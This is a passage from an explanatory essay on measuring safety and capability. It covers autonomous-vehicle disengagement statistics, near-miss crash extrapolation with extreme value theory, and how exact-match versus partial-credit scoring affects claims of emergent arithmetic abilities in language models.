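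It does show that a car with a very good score can have a dangerous fault that the score would probably never reveal. The car's worst error was to start moving again after the first impact, with a person underneath. A test driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have kept the car still, so nobody would have learned what the software would do next. Collisions like this are also so rare that 863,111 miles of supervised driving may not include one.

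Other evidence about Cruise covers many more events. In 2021 and 2022, California's DMV began receiving reports of driverless cars stopped in the road, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). Federal regulators opened an investigation into such stops by Cruise's cars in December 2022, just after the period covered by the company's record score. A year later, Cruise told CNBC that its driverless cars received remote assistance every four to five miles on average. This doesn't contradict the disengagement score of 95,901 miles, because many requests for help have nothing to do with danger, but the score didn't mean that the cars could drive that far without human help.

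### Tesla's volunteers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers and brakes but needs the driver's constant attention. California treats it as driver assistance, so Tesla does not have to report its customers' takeovers. Some owners log their own miles and disengagements for each software version on a website called the FSD Community Tracker. They mark a disengagement as critical if it was needed for safety, for example because the car was about to run a red light. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has converted these data into a time horizon.

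The volunteers are not a random sample of Tesla drivers, and the drives they log may not be a random sample of their own driving. Suppose they make 10,000 trips of ten miles each, and 200 of those trips have one critical disengagement each. The true average is then 500 miles per critical disengagement. If the volunteers log all 200 of those trips but forget half of the others, the website will show 255 miles. If they log all the other trips but leave out half of the 200, perhaps because they like the product, it will show 990 miles. More volunteers would reduce the random error but not this bias.

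Comparisons between software versions are also difficult because the first owners to install a new version may be the keenest and have the newest cars, so the average can change as others install it. Owners also learn where the system struggles and may switch it off beforehand, which raises the score without improving the software. Each owner also decides what counts as a critical disengagement. People can still use the website to spot a large change between versions, but they can't use it to reliably estimate how often the system would crash without supervision.

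### The trend within one company

Defenders of the measure can accept most of these objections. If one company keeps the same roads, reporting rules and standards for its test drivers, then p and f stay roughly constant, and a fall in disengagements must come from a fall in dangerous errors. Google's early figures seem to show such progress. According to Automotive Fleet, the company's distance per disengagement of one type rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later. An almost sevenfold improvement is hard to attribute to changes in reporting alone.

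The companies have used the measure this way while criticising it. Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its rate in 2018, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles. Two years later, according to The Robot Report, it said the figures had "limited value" for assessing its system or comparing it with others. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote in 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A year later, Detroit News reports, another Cruise executive said the company was proud of halving its rate. These positions are compatible because a measure can show that a car is improving without showing that it is good enough.

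Disengagement rates are a reliable measure of a car's progress only if conditions stay the same. Test drivers may step in less as they come to trust a car, which exaggerates its progress. Developers also move to harder streets as their cars improve, which hides progress. Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while its disengagements rose from 103 to 244. That change is far too large to be due to chance, but the totals don't show whether the software, the roads or the drivers caused it.

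The descriptions that came with the totals were often more informative. In an early report, summarised in Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the car-parts maker Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles and listed causes including construction zones, emergency vehicles, poor lane markings and a failure to detect a traffic light. An engineer or regulator can investigate these causes even if the average is useless for predicting crashes.

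### What California requires now

In April 2025, the DMV proposed to expand disengagement reporting. Companies would have had to report monthly and include takeovers they later judged unnecessary based on simulations. Only expected takeovers, such as those at the end of a planned test, would have been exempt. After companies objected, the department dropped disengagement reports altogether. It adopted the final rules in April 2026.

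California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. The department accepted the companies' argument that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The document also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. Part of the problem was how companies applied the definition, and the 2025 draft would have reduced their discretion.

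The new rules replace the single count with several:

| Type of testing | What companies report |
|---|---|
| With a test driver | Takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Without a driver | Immobilisations, in which the car cannot continue and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Both | Monthly mileage and episodes of hard braking |

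The first category will exclude many harmless takeovers but may also exclude some important ones. For example, if the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's path, a company could argue that there was no malfunction to report. Immobilisation counts include the stranded cars that disengagement reports missed, but they would not have included Cruise's most dangerous error, when a car moved although it should have stayed still.

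The DMV can also act on a pattern of incidents without waiting for any score to get worse. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

Hard braking is the closest of the new measures to a graded score. Companies must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's sensors can record how hard it braked, how far away the obstacle was and how fast the gap was closing, whether or not anyone is at the wheel.

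## Near misses: from time to collision to crash probability

California's new hard-braking reports still turn a continuous quantity, deceleration, into a count. A car that brakes at 5.1 metres per second squared can appear in the figures, but one that brakes at 4.9 cannot. Traffic researchers have finer measures of how close each encounter came to a collision. They also have a statistical method for estimating crash frequency from close encounters alone.

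### Measuring a close encounter

The best-known measure is time to collision, which *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) credits to a 1972 paper by Hayward. It is the time until two road users touch if both keep their current speed and direction. When one vehicle is directly behind another, time to collision equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) towards a stationary van 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 20 / 10 = 2 seconds.

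Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just prevent the collision. For a closing speed v and a gap d it equals v² / 2d, here 100 / 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared. If the driver does nothing, both measures get worse:

| Time without braking | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² |
| 1.375 s | 6.25 m | 0.625 s | 8 m/s² |
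| 1.5 s | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0 m | 0 s | Too late |

Tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 8 metres per second squared, so this driver has 1.375 seconds to start braking fully. By then the car is still about six metres from the van, but braking any later will not prevent a crash.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the next one reaching it. If a car reaches the spot 1.5 seconds after a cyclist has left it, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds, even if the car was never going to hit the cyclist. Time to collision is undefined in that case because it requires a collision course. Borsos, Farah and colleagues, in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, point out that people who are not strictly on a collision course may still take evasive action as if they were.

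These are natural graded measures because geometry determines the value at which a close encounter becomes a crash. Two vehicles collide when the gap between them, and with it the time to collision, reaches zero. A post-encroachment time of zero or less means both were in the same place at once. Blood pressure, by contrast, has no known value at which a patient dies.

Each measure misses some kinds of bad driving, though. Two cars travelling 3 metres apart at 20 metres per second have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite. If the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the driver behind has less than 0.9 seconds before the cars touch. A low collision rate doesn't show that a car drives safely either. According to *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), a policy of standing still achieves a collision rate of zero in a simulation contest run by Waymo. The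 driving benchmark nuPlan therefore combines the smallest time to collision with progress and comfort, but its score drops to zero after any collision that was the car's fault.

### Counting hard braking

The simplest way to use such measures is to count the encounters that pass a threshold. Google researchers did this with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, the company's software for cars. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) reports that roads with more hard braking had significantly higher crash rates. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that braking data from connected vehicles can give an early sign of higher risk.

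These findings come from comparing roads. A junction with poor visibility may cause both hard braking and crashes, so a highway authority can use hard braking to find the junction before crashes accumulate. The findings don't show that a driving system is more dangerous if it brakes hard more often than another system on the same road, since it may be detecting more hazards.

A count of near misses also doesn't tell us how many crashes to expect. The old method multiplied the count by a fixed ratio, which Campbell thought was probably too simple. Extreme value theory instead uses how close the near misses came to being crashes. If the shortest times to collision at a junction cluster around 2 seconds and rarely fall below 1.5, a crash is less likely there than at a junction where they range down to 0.3 seconds.

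### How the extrapolation works

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate the flood that comes once in a century from a few decades of records. Songchitruksa and Tarko, two engineers at Purdue University, published an early application to roads in a 2006 paper on right-angle crashes. Their research report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, gives the full method.

The engineers film a junction, measure the post-encroachment time of every crossing and divide the day into 15-minute blocks. They keep the closest encounters from each block and reverse the sign of their times, so that 2 seconds becomes −2 and a larger number means a closer encounter. A crash is then any value of zero or more. They fit a curve to these block maxima and calculate how much of it lies above zero.

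The curve has a known form. Averages of many independent observations tend towards the bell curve, and there is a similar theorem for maxima. If the largest of many independent observations, suitably rescaled, settles into any pattern at all, that pattern belongs to one family, the generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that a block's maximum is at most z is

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

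The location μ sets where typical maxima lie and the scale σ how widely they spread. The shape ξ controls how quickly the tail dies away. The chance of a crash in one block is what remains above zero:

p = 1 − G(0) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Take a junction with a location of −2 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds. Since μ/σ is −5, the square bracket becomes 1 + 5ξ. With a shape of −0.10, that is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power of 10 is 0.00098, so the chance of a crash is about 0.1% per block. A year of 12-hour days has 17,520 blocks, which gives 17 crashes. Other shapes give very different answers:

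| Shape ξ | Chance of a crash per block | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.3% | 55 |
| −0.10 | 0.1% | 17 |
| −0.15 | 0.01% | 1.7 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A curve with a negative shape ends at a finite limit, μ − σ/ξ. With a shape of −0.20, the limit is −2 + 2 = 0, which is where crashes begin.

These curves are hard to tell apart using the observed encounters. With a shape of −0.05, the closest encounter in a typical block has a post-encroachment time of 1.85 seconds, and one block in ten has an encounter closer than 1.15 seconds. With a shape of −0.20, the figures are 1.86 and 1.28 seconds. An engineer has to decide between 55 crashes a year and none from a difference of about an eighth of a second in the closest tenth of the blocks.

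Eight hours of video is not enough to settle that. The shape is the hardest parameter to estimate, and in Songchitruksa and Tarko's data its standard error ranged from about 0.06 to 0.23, depending on the junction. With an estimate of −0.10 and a standard error of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.10. In the example above, shapes within that interval give predictions from no crashes to about 300 a year.

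Another version of the method keeps every encounter closer than a chosen threshold, instead of a few from each block. The amounts by which these encounters pass the threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of passing it by more than y is (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), where s is a scale parameter. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this version to time to collision. This version wastes less data when several close encounters fall in the same block, but someone has to choose the threshold. A loose threshold includes ordinary driving, for which the formula does not hold, and a strict one leaves too few encounters. Both versions have the same shape parameter ξ, so switching between them doesn't remove the difficulty.

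The method still has advantages over a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. It needs no crash records. It also allows the ratio to vary, which *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) counts as a considerable benefit. A new junction or driving system can have its own curve.

### Predicted and observed crashes

Flood engineers cannot wait a century to check a forecast, but road engineers can compare theirs with crash records. Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed signal-controlled junctions in Indiana for eight hours each. The automatic video systems they tried were not accurate enough, so they measured the times by hand, frame by frame. They dropped four of the 16 junctions because close encounters there were too rare, then predicted four years of daytime right-angle crashes at the other 12:

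| Junction | Encounters of 6 s or less in 8 hours | Predicted crashes | 95% interval | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 311 | 35.6 | 0–850 | 18 |
| B | 327 | 387 | 4–1,981 | 7 |
| C | 268 | 9.6 | 0–657 | 7 |
| D | 106 | 0 | 0–0 | 7 |
| E | 98 | 6.5 | 0–169 | 6 |
| F | 69 | 0 | 0–253 | 4 |
| G | 116 | 1.4 | 0–44 | 3 |
| H | 54 | 0 | 0–0 | 3 |
| I | 104 | 0.4 | 0–100 | 1 |
| J | 79 | 0 | 0–0 | 1 |
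| K | 31 | 0 | 0–291 | 1 |
| L | 38 | 0 | 0–112 | 0 |

Some of the predictions are impressive for a single day's filming. Without junction B, the correlation between predicted and actual crashes is 0.93, which the engineers called very promising. Much of that correlation comes from junction A, which had by far the most crashes of the remaining 11 junctions. Leaving it out too lowers the correlation to 0.64.

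The errors were also large. Again without junction B, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 5.99 crashes, while the average junction had 4.64. Predicting 4.64 crashes for every junction would have given a smaller error, 4.85, although calculating that average requires the crash records. The 95% intervals contained the actual count at nine of the 12 junctions, but most of them were too wide to be useful. At the other three junctions, the model gave almost no chance of any crashes, but there were seven, three and one.

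Across all 12 junctions, the simple count of close encounters has a correlation of 0.76 with actual crashes, while the extreme value predictions have a correlation of only 0.22 because of junction B. The count cannot predict the number of crashes unless it is calibrated with past crashes, but a city that only wants to know which junctions to repair first might do better with it.

A short time between cars can be a misleading sign of danger. Traffic often backed up into Junction B, so cars crept across each other's paths with little time between them and almost no danger of a violent collision. The first version of the model predicted 842 crashes. The engineers then removed the encounters with the slowest-moving vehicles and refined the model, but the final prediction was still 387 crashes, 55 times the actual count.

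The first version had also predicted no crashes at 12 of the 16 junctions. The engineers therefore let the location parameter vary with the number of close encounters in each block and, at some junctions, with traffic volume. They chose these additions for their fit to the encounters, not the crashes. But they looked for a better model partly because the first one predicted too few crashes, so the comparison was not a completely blind test. In a simulation, they found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. This gain in speed depends on the curve having the right form.

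Later studies applied the method to other kinds of crash. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* used post-encroachment times from 4,189 lane changes to test and compare the two versions. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* compared them for head-on collisions during overtaking, measuring the smallest time to collision with the oncoming vehicle.

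### Automated cars as moving sensors

Automated cars remove the need to measure encounters by hand, because their sensors record the position and speed of nearby objects. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anis and colleagues used such recordings from six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated time to collision in two dimensions, to include sideways movement, and fitted generalised extreme value models to estimate crash risk in real time. Their model is hierarchical, so the estimates for places with few near misses also use data from the other places. This makes estimates of the shape parameter less erratic, but only if the places resemble each other.

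*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to crash risk along a whole corridor. It adds the road's layout and near misses with fixed objects as well as with vehicles.

These studies estimate how dangerous a stretch of road is at a given moment. To assess a driving system, researchers would need to fit the curve to that system's own encounters and compare the prediction with its actual crashes. Waymo has now had enough injury crashes for such a test, but it has had only three serious crashes, so a test of predictions for those would be weak.

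### Crashes that do not start as near misses

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* states that estimating crash probability from near misses assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond the observed data. For this to work, a crash must be a more extreme version of a near miss. Some crashes have a different cause from the near misses around them, and more data on ordinary near misses won't reveal those crashes.

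If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 7 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the time to collision goes from undefined to 0.7 seconds. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, it has 4 metres left in which to brake. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it will still be moving at 6 metres per second, or 13 miles per hour, when it hits the pedestrian. A fleet could pass thousands of parked vans without recording one near miss, and a curve fitted to its other encounters would not include this danger.

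The best protection is to slow down beforehand. At 6 metres per second, the same car would have 5.2 metres left after reacting and would need only 2.25 metres to stop. But slowing down improves the car's near-miss score only when somebody steps out, and on many occasions nobody does.

Perception failures cause a similar problem. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 crossing pedestrians a month. It brakes smoothly for everyone it detects, with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, but fails to detect one pedestrian in 200,000. A curve fitted to a month of encounters would probably put the collision risk at or near zero, when the true rate could be one collision every two months. The near misses show how well the car brakes for pedestrians it has detected, which doesn't help estimate how often it will hit one it failed to detect. If the fleet calculates gaps from its own sensors, an undetected pedestrian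 who jumps clear won't appear in the near-miss records.

Developers can look for perception failures by counting how often one type of sensor misses an object that the others detect. If three sensors each miss one object in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same object in one case in a billion. All three will miss the same object far more often if fog or an unusual object causes them to fail together. Repeated misses by two sensors at once are therefore a warning, even if the third has always prevented a crash.

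Automated cars may also keep different gaps than human drivers do. Suppose one in 10,000 human encounters with less than a second to spare ends in a crash. An automated car that measures distances precisely and monitors the road constantly might routinely pass others with less than a second to spare and crash once in a million such encounters. Applying the human ratio would overestimate its crashes by a factor of 100. The same ratio would give far too low an estimate for a car that keeps generous gaps but sometimes fails to detect a cyclist. In both cases, the near-miss measure fails Prentice's criterion.

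Waymo's crashes have fallen more for some types than for others, which suggests that no single ratio of crashes to near misses taken from human drivers would work. Such a ratio would predict every type of crash correctly only if near misses of each type had fallen by the same percentage as crashes of that type.

Fitting a new extreme value curve to the automated car's own encounters avoids using the ratio from human drivers. But it still assumes that the car's crashes lie on the same curve as its near misses, which validation studies on human drivers cannot confirm. The meaning of a gap also depends on the setting, since half a metre between vehicles is normal in a car park but alarming on a motorway.

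*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) compares each encounter with others in similar circumstances. It grades the encounter by how many similar ones it would take to have a 50% chance of at least one as close. If 1% of similar encounters are closer than 2 metres, it would take about 69 to have a 50% chance of one that close, because the chance that all 69 stay at least 2 metres apart is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. The grade measures how unusual an encounter was, but unusual encounters are not always dangerous, particularly with a new type of driver.

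Finally, these measures don't cover what happens after the first impact. The Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her. While stopped, it had no closing speed and therefore no finite time to collision, so it counted as perfectly safe by that measure.

### Severity, simulation and the competent driver

One response to these problems is to weight each encounter by the harm a collision would do. At a time to collision of 1 second, a car closing at 2 metres per second needs to brake at only 1 metre per second squared, but a car closing at 20 metres per second needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared. Required deceleration therefore distinguishes a slow-moving queue from a fast approach even when the time to collision is the same.

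A fuller score multiplies the chance of a collision by the chance that it would seriously injure someone, which for two vehicles depends largely on delta-V. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of a bump that causes serious injury one time in 1,000 is a risk of 1 in 100,000. A 0.1% chance of a crash that causes serious injury three times in ten is a risk of 30 in 100,000, which is 30 times higher even though the collision is less likely. This weighting would have helped at junction B, where most of the short times to collision involved slow cars, but it does not help with pedestrians whom the car never detected.

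In a simulated counterfactual, an engineer reruns a recorded encounter many times with changes, such as the driver reacting later or the pedestrian stepping out sooner, and counts how often it ends in a crash. In the encounter with the stationary van, a driver has 1.375 seconds to start braking. If reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 0.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 0.9% of drivers will brake too late. With a gap of 25 metres instead of 20, drivers have 1.875 seconds, and the share falls to about one in two million.

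This gives a link function with a physical explanation, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reaction times. If one driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone and doesn't react at all, the risk at 25 metres is at least 0.1%, almost 2,000 times the previous figure. The hard part is now estimating the tail of the drivers' reaction times rather than the tail of the encounters. For an automated car, the equivalent is the chance that it fails to respond, which the developer may know no better than the crash rate.

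*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* uses machine learning to help generate near misses in simulated rather than real traffic, then extrapolates from them to crashes. Simulation can supply as many encounters as needed, which reduces the random error in the shape parameter. But if the simulated drivers are more careful or more alike than real ones, the crash estimate will be wrong, and adding encounters will make it more precise without correcting it.

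Another option is to ask what a competent driver would have done. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, defines a safe following distance as one that lets a car stop in time even if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Leaving out any acceleration before the car responds, the distance is

d = vt + v² / 2b − w² / 2c

where v is the car's speed, t its response time, b the braking it can be relied on to apply, w the speed of the vehicle ahead and c the hardest braking of that vehicle. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 and c = 8, the car needs 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 metres. The two cars that were 3 metres apart, with an infinite time to collision, fail this test clearly.

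A model of a competent driver also helps to separate bad luck from bad driving. When the pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a human driver would have to start braking in less than a tenth of a second to stop in time, which nobody can do. If the comparison starts at that moment, the automated car would not be blamed for the crash. Starting ten seconds earlier could show whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside the van. The result depends on when the comparison starts and how careful the model driver is, and people have to choose both.

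Simulation can also test what a car does after an impact. A developer can put a simulated person under a simulated car and check that the car stays still. But someone has to think of that scenario first, and a list drawn only from recorded near misses would not contain it.

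## Addition problems: exact match against credit for each digit

The gap between two vehicles is a natural measure of a near miss, but there is no equally natural measure for a wrong answer to a sum. Someone has to decide whether 399 or 900 should score higher as an answer to 399 + 1, and that decision affects whether a language model seems to learn arithmetic suddenly or gradually.

The usual score for arithmetic is exact match, which gives 1 to an answer identical to the correct one and 0 to any other. A more lenient score gives credit for each correct digit. The same models can look very different under the two scores, and this difference was central to a long dispute over emergent abilities.

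### The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tests on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called the abilities tested emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Each model saw two solved examples before each new problem. OpenAI introduced the GPT-3 family of models in 2020. Their scores stayed close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at 68 billion parameters. Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers required the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion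 parameters.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that exact match might hide steady gains on long answers, so they also looked at cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Both models are almost always wrong, so exact match hardly distinguishes them. On all six tasks they checked, the loss of the smaller LaMDA models fell as size increased, while their scores stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues still called the abilities emergent, because they could not use the loss to predict the size at which correct answers would appear.

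The size at which models begin to beat chance on a given task also varies between model families. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which are better training data and PaLM's splitting of numbers into single digits.

### Raising p to the power L

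Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had produced the jumps. They start from the well-known finding that average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. They write the loss of a model with N parameters as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly too.

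Suppose for simplicity that each digit is one token and that the answer has L digits. Exact match requires every digit to be right. If each is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, then

- probability of an exact match = p × p × … × p = p^L
- average number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

| Chance that a digit is right (p) | Exact match, 5 digits | Exact match, 10 digits | Average wrong digits out of 5 | Average wrong digits out of 10 |
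|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

If a model gets each digit right with probability p, the average number of wrong digits falls linearly as p rises. Exact-match accuracy on ten-digit answers rises by only 11 percentage points as p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, but by almost 80 as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99.

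Suppose the loss per digit halves each time a model becomes ten times larger, so that three successive models have losses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their five-digit answers would contain 3.2, 2.0 and 1.1 wrong digits on average, which looks like steady progress. Their exact-match scores would be 0.7%, 8% and 29%, which makes it look as if the larger models have an ability that the smallest one lacks.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that rarely answers correctly can score zero. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one ten-digit answer in 1,000 right, so it has a 38% chance of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. A researcher needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, by the same rule that gave the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death.

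### How carrying breaks the formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong digit does not make the others more likely to be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

Carrying is an obvious reason for errors to occur together. To add 399 and 1, a pupil writes 0 in the units column and carries 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and require another carry to the hundreds. A pupil who forgets the first carry but makes no other mistake gets 390, in which both the tens and hundreds digits are wrong.

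Sums also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every digit right on sums without carrying, which make up half of a test, and 60% of the digits right on the rest. It gets 80% of all digits right, so the formula predicts an exact match on 33% of five-digit answers. But even if errors are independent within each kind of sum, the model gets all the sums without carrying right and 8% of the others, or 54% of the whole test.

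If a model gets 80% of the digits right on five-digit answers, its exact-match score can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is zero if every answer contains exactly one wrong digit, and 80% if all the wrong digits fall in the same fifth of the answers. One model can therefore get more digits right than another but fewer whole answers right.

The chance of getting a digit right, p, also varies from digit to digit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how small networks learn arithmetic, cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind language models, break multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different methods at different positions. This supports treating digits as natural parts of the task, but not assuming that a model is equally likely to get each one right. The formula can explain why a curve bends upwards even if it isn't accurate enough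 to show where a particular model lies on it.

### Scoring the same answers again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI then offered in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, after showing them two solved examples.

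The models' answers were scored by exact match and by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn an answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token, turning 4000 into 400 takes one deletion, and turning 900 into 400 takes one replacement. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. Under token edit distance, the same answers improved smoothly, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

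The small models had scored zero because the original test had too few questions to detect their low accuracy. On larger test sets, every model in the family did better than chance, even by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

The next evidence came from BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use these two metrics. If nearly all do, nearly all jumps would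 appear under them whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and scored the same outputs again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

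Finally, the researchers deliberately produced sharp curves in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed threshold, the count rose sharply. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also improved steadily with size, but the improvement looked abrupt when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a group right.

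The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a sudden rise in scores. The GPT-3 experiment is better evidence that this happened in arithmetic, although it covered only four models and two kinds of problem. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities. The models they tested are now outdated, but their argument about scoring applies to any model.

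### Only 38 answers 15 + 23

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. The answer 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei thinks any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

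The sum 399 + 1 = 400 shows how arbitrary:

| Answer | Wrong digits | Error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 3 | 1 |
| 390 | 2 | 10 |
| 900 | 1 | 500 |

Counting wrong digits ranks these three answers in the opposite order from measuring their distance from 400. If a model writes each number as a single token, token edit distance scores all three the same, since each is one replacement away from the correct answer.

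A shopkeeper would prefer an answer that is off by 1, while a teacher might be most encouraged by 390, since that pupil can add columns and only needs to learn to carry. To measure a language model's progress, the most useful score is the one that best predicts when correct answers will become common. Finding that score requires comparing the scores with what later models do, since inspecting the wrong answers isn't enough to identify it.

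Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very significant if it let researchers predict exact match, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. He also describes benchmarks as an "optimization function" for researchers, who will improve whatever the benchmark rewards. If a benchmark gives credit for each correct digit, a model that gets one digit wrong in every five-digit answer scores 80% with no correct answers.

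He also replies that a smoother score does not always give a smoother curve. When LaMDA models transliterated words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even their cross-entropy loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but on the arithmetic test the loss was slightly smoother than exact match. Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in two texts. They still found a jump at the same model size.

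Those partial-credit results are weaker evidence than the kink in the loss. A model that answers with a single number and gets one digit wrong gains little from credit for matching words. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the version of ROUGE used in BIG-bench is itself a sharp metric, which falls steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

Wei's best examples may be the tasks on which larger models do worse over several sizes before suddenly improving. A steady rise in p can't produce that pattern under the p^L model, because p^L rises whenever p does. Something else must have changed, either in the models or in how their growing abilities interact with the questions.

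### When nobody knows the parts

Addition is an unusually easy case for partial credit, because the answer comes in digits and the method is well known. Even in multiplication, the number of correct digits in the answer can be a poor measure of how much of the method a pupil got right. To work out 47 × 38, a pupil multiplies 47 by 8 to get 376, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds them to get 1,786. A pupil who calculates 47 × 3 = 141 but forgets the zero gets 376 + 141 = 517. That is three edits away from the correct four-digit answer, although the pupil did both multiplications and the addition correctly. A pupil who wrongly thinks that 47 × 8 is 476 gets 1,886, which is only one edit away.

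A marker can fix this by checking the steps, if the steps are known. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric. He denies that this makes all emergence a mirage, because he worries that we may not know the steps of a complex task until somebody has solved it.

In the formula, this means that L is unknown and nobody can measure p for each part. After someone finds a proof, we may learn that it needed ten steps and that models had been improving at each of them for years, but researchers could not have tested models on those steps beforehand. Barak concludes that even if we could predict a larger model's loss exactly, we might not be able to predict which tasks it could solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

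### Evidence since 2023

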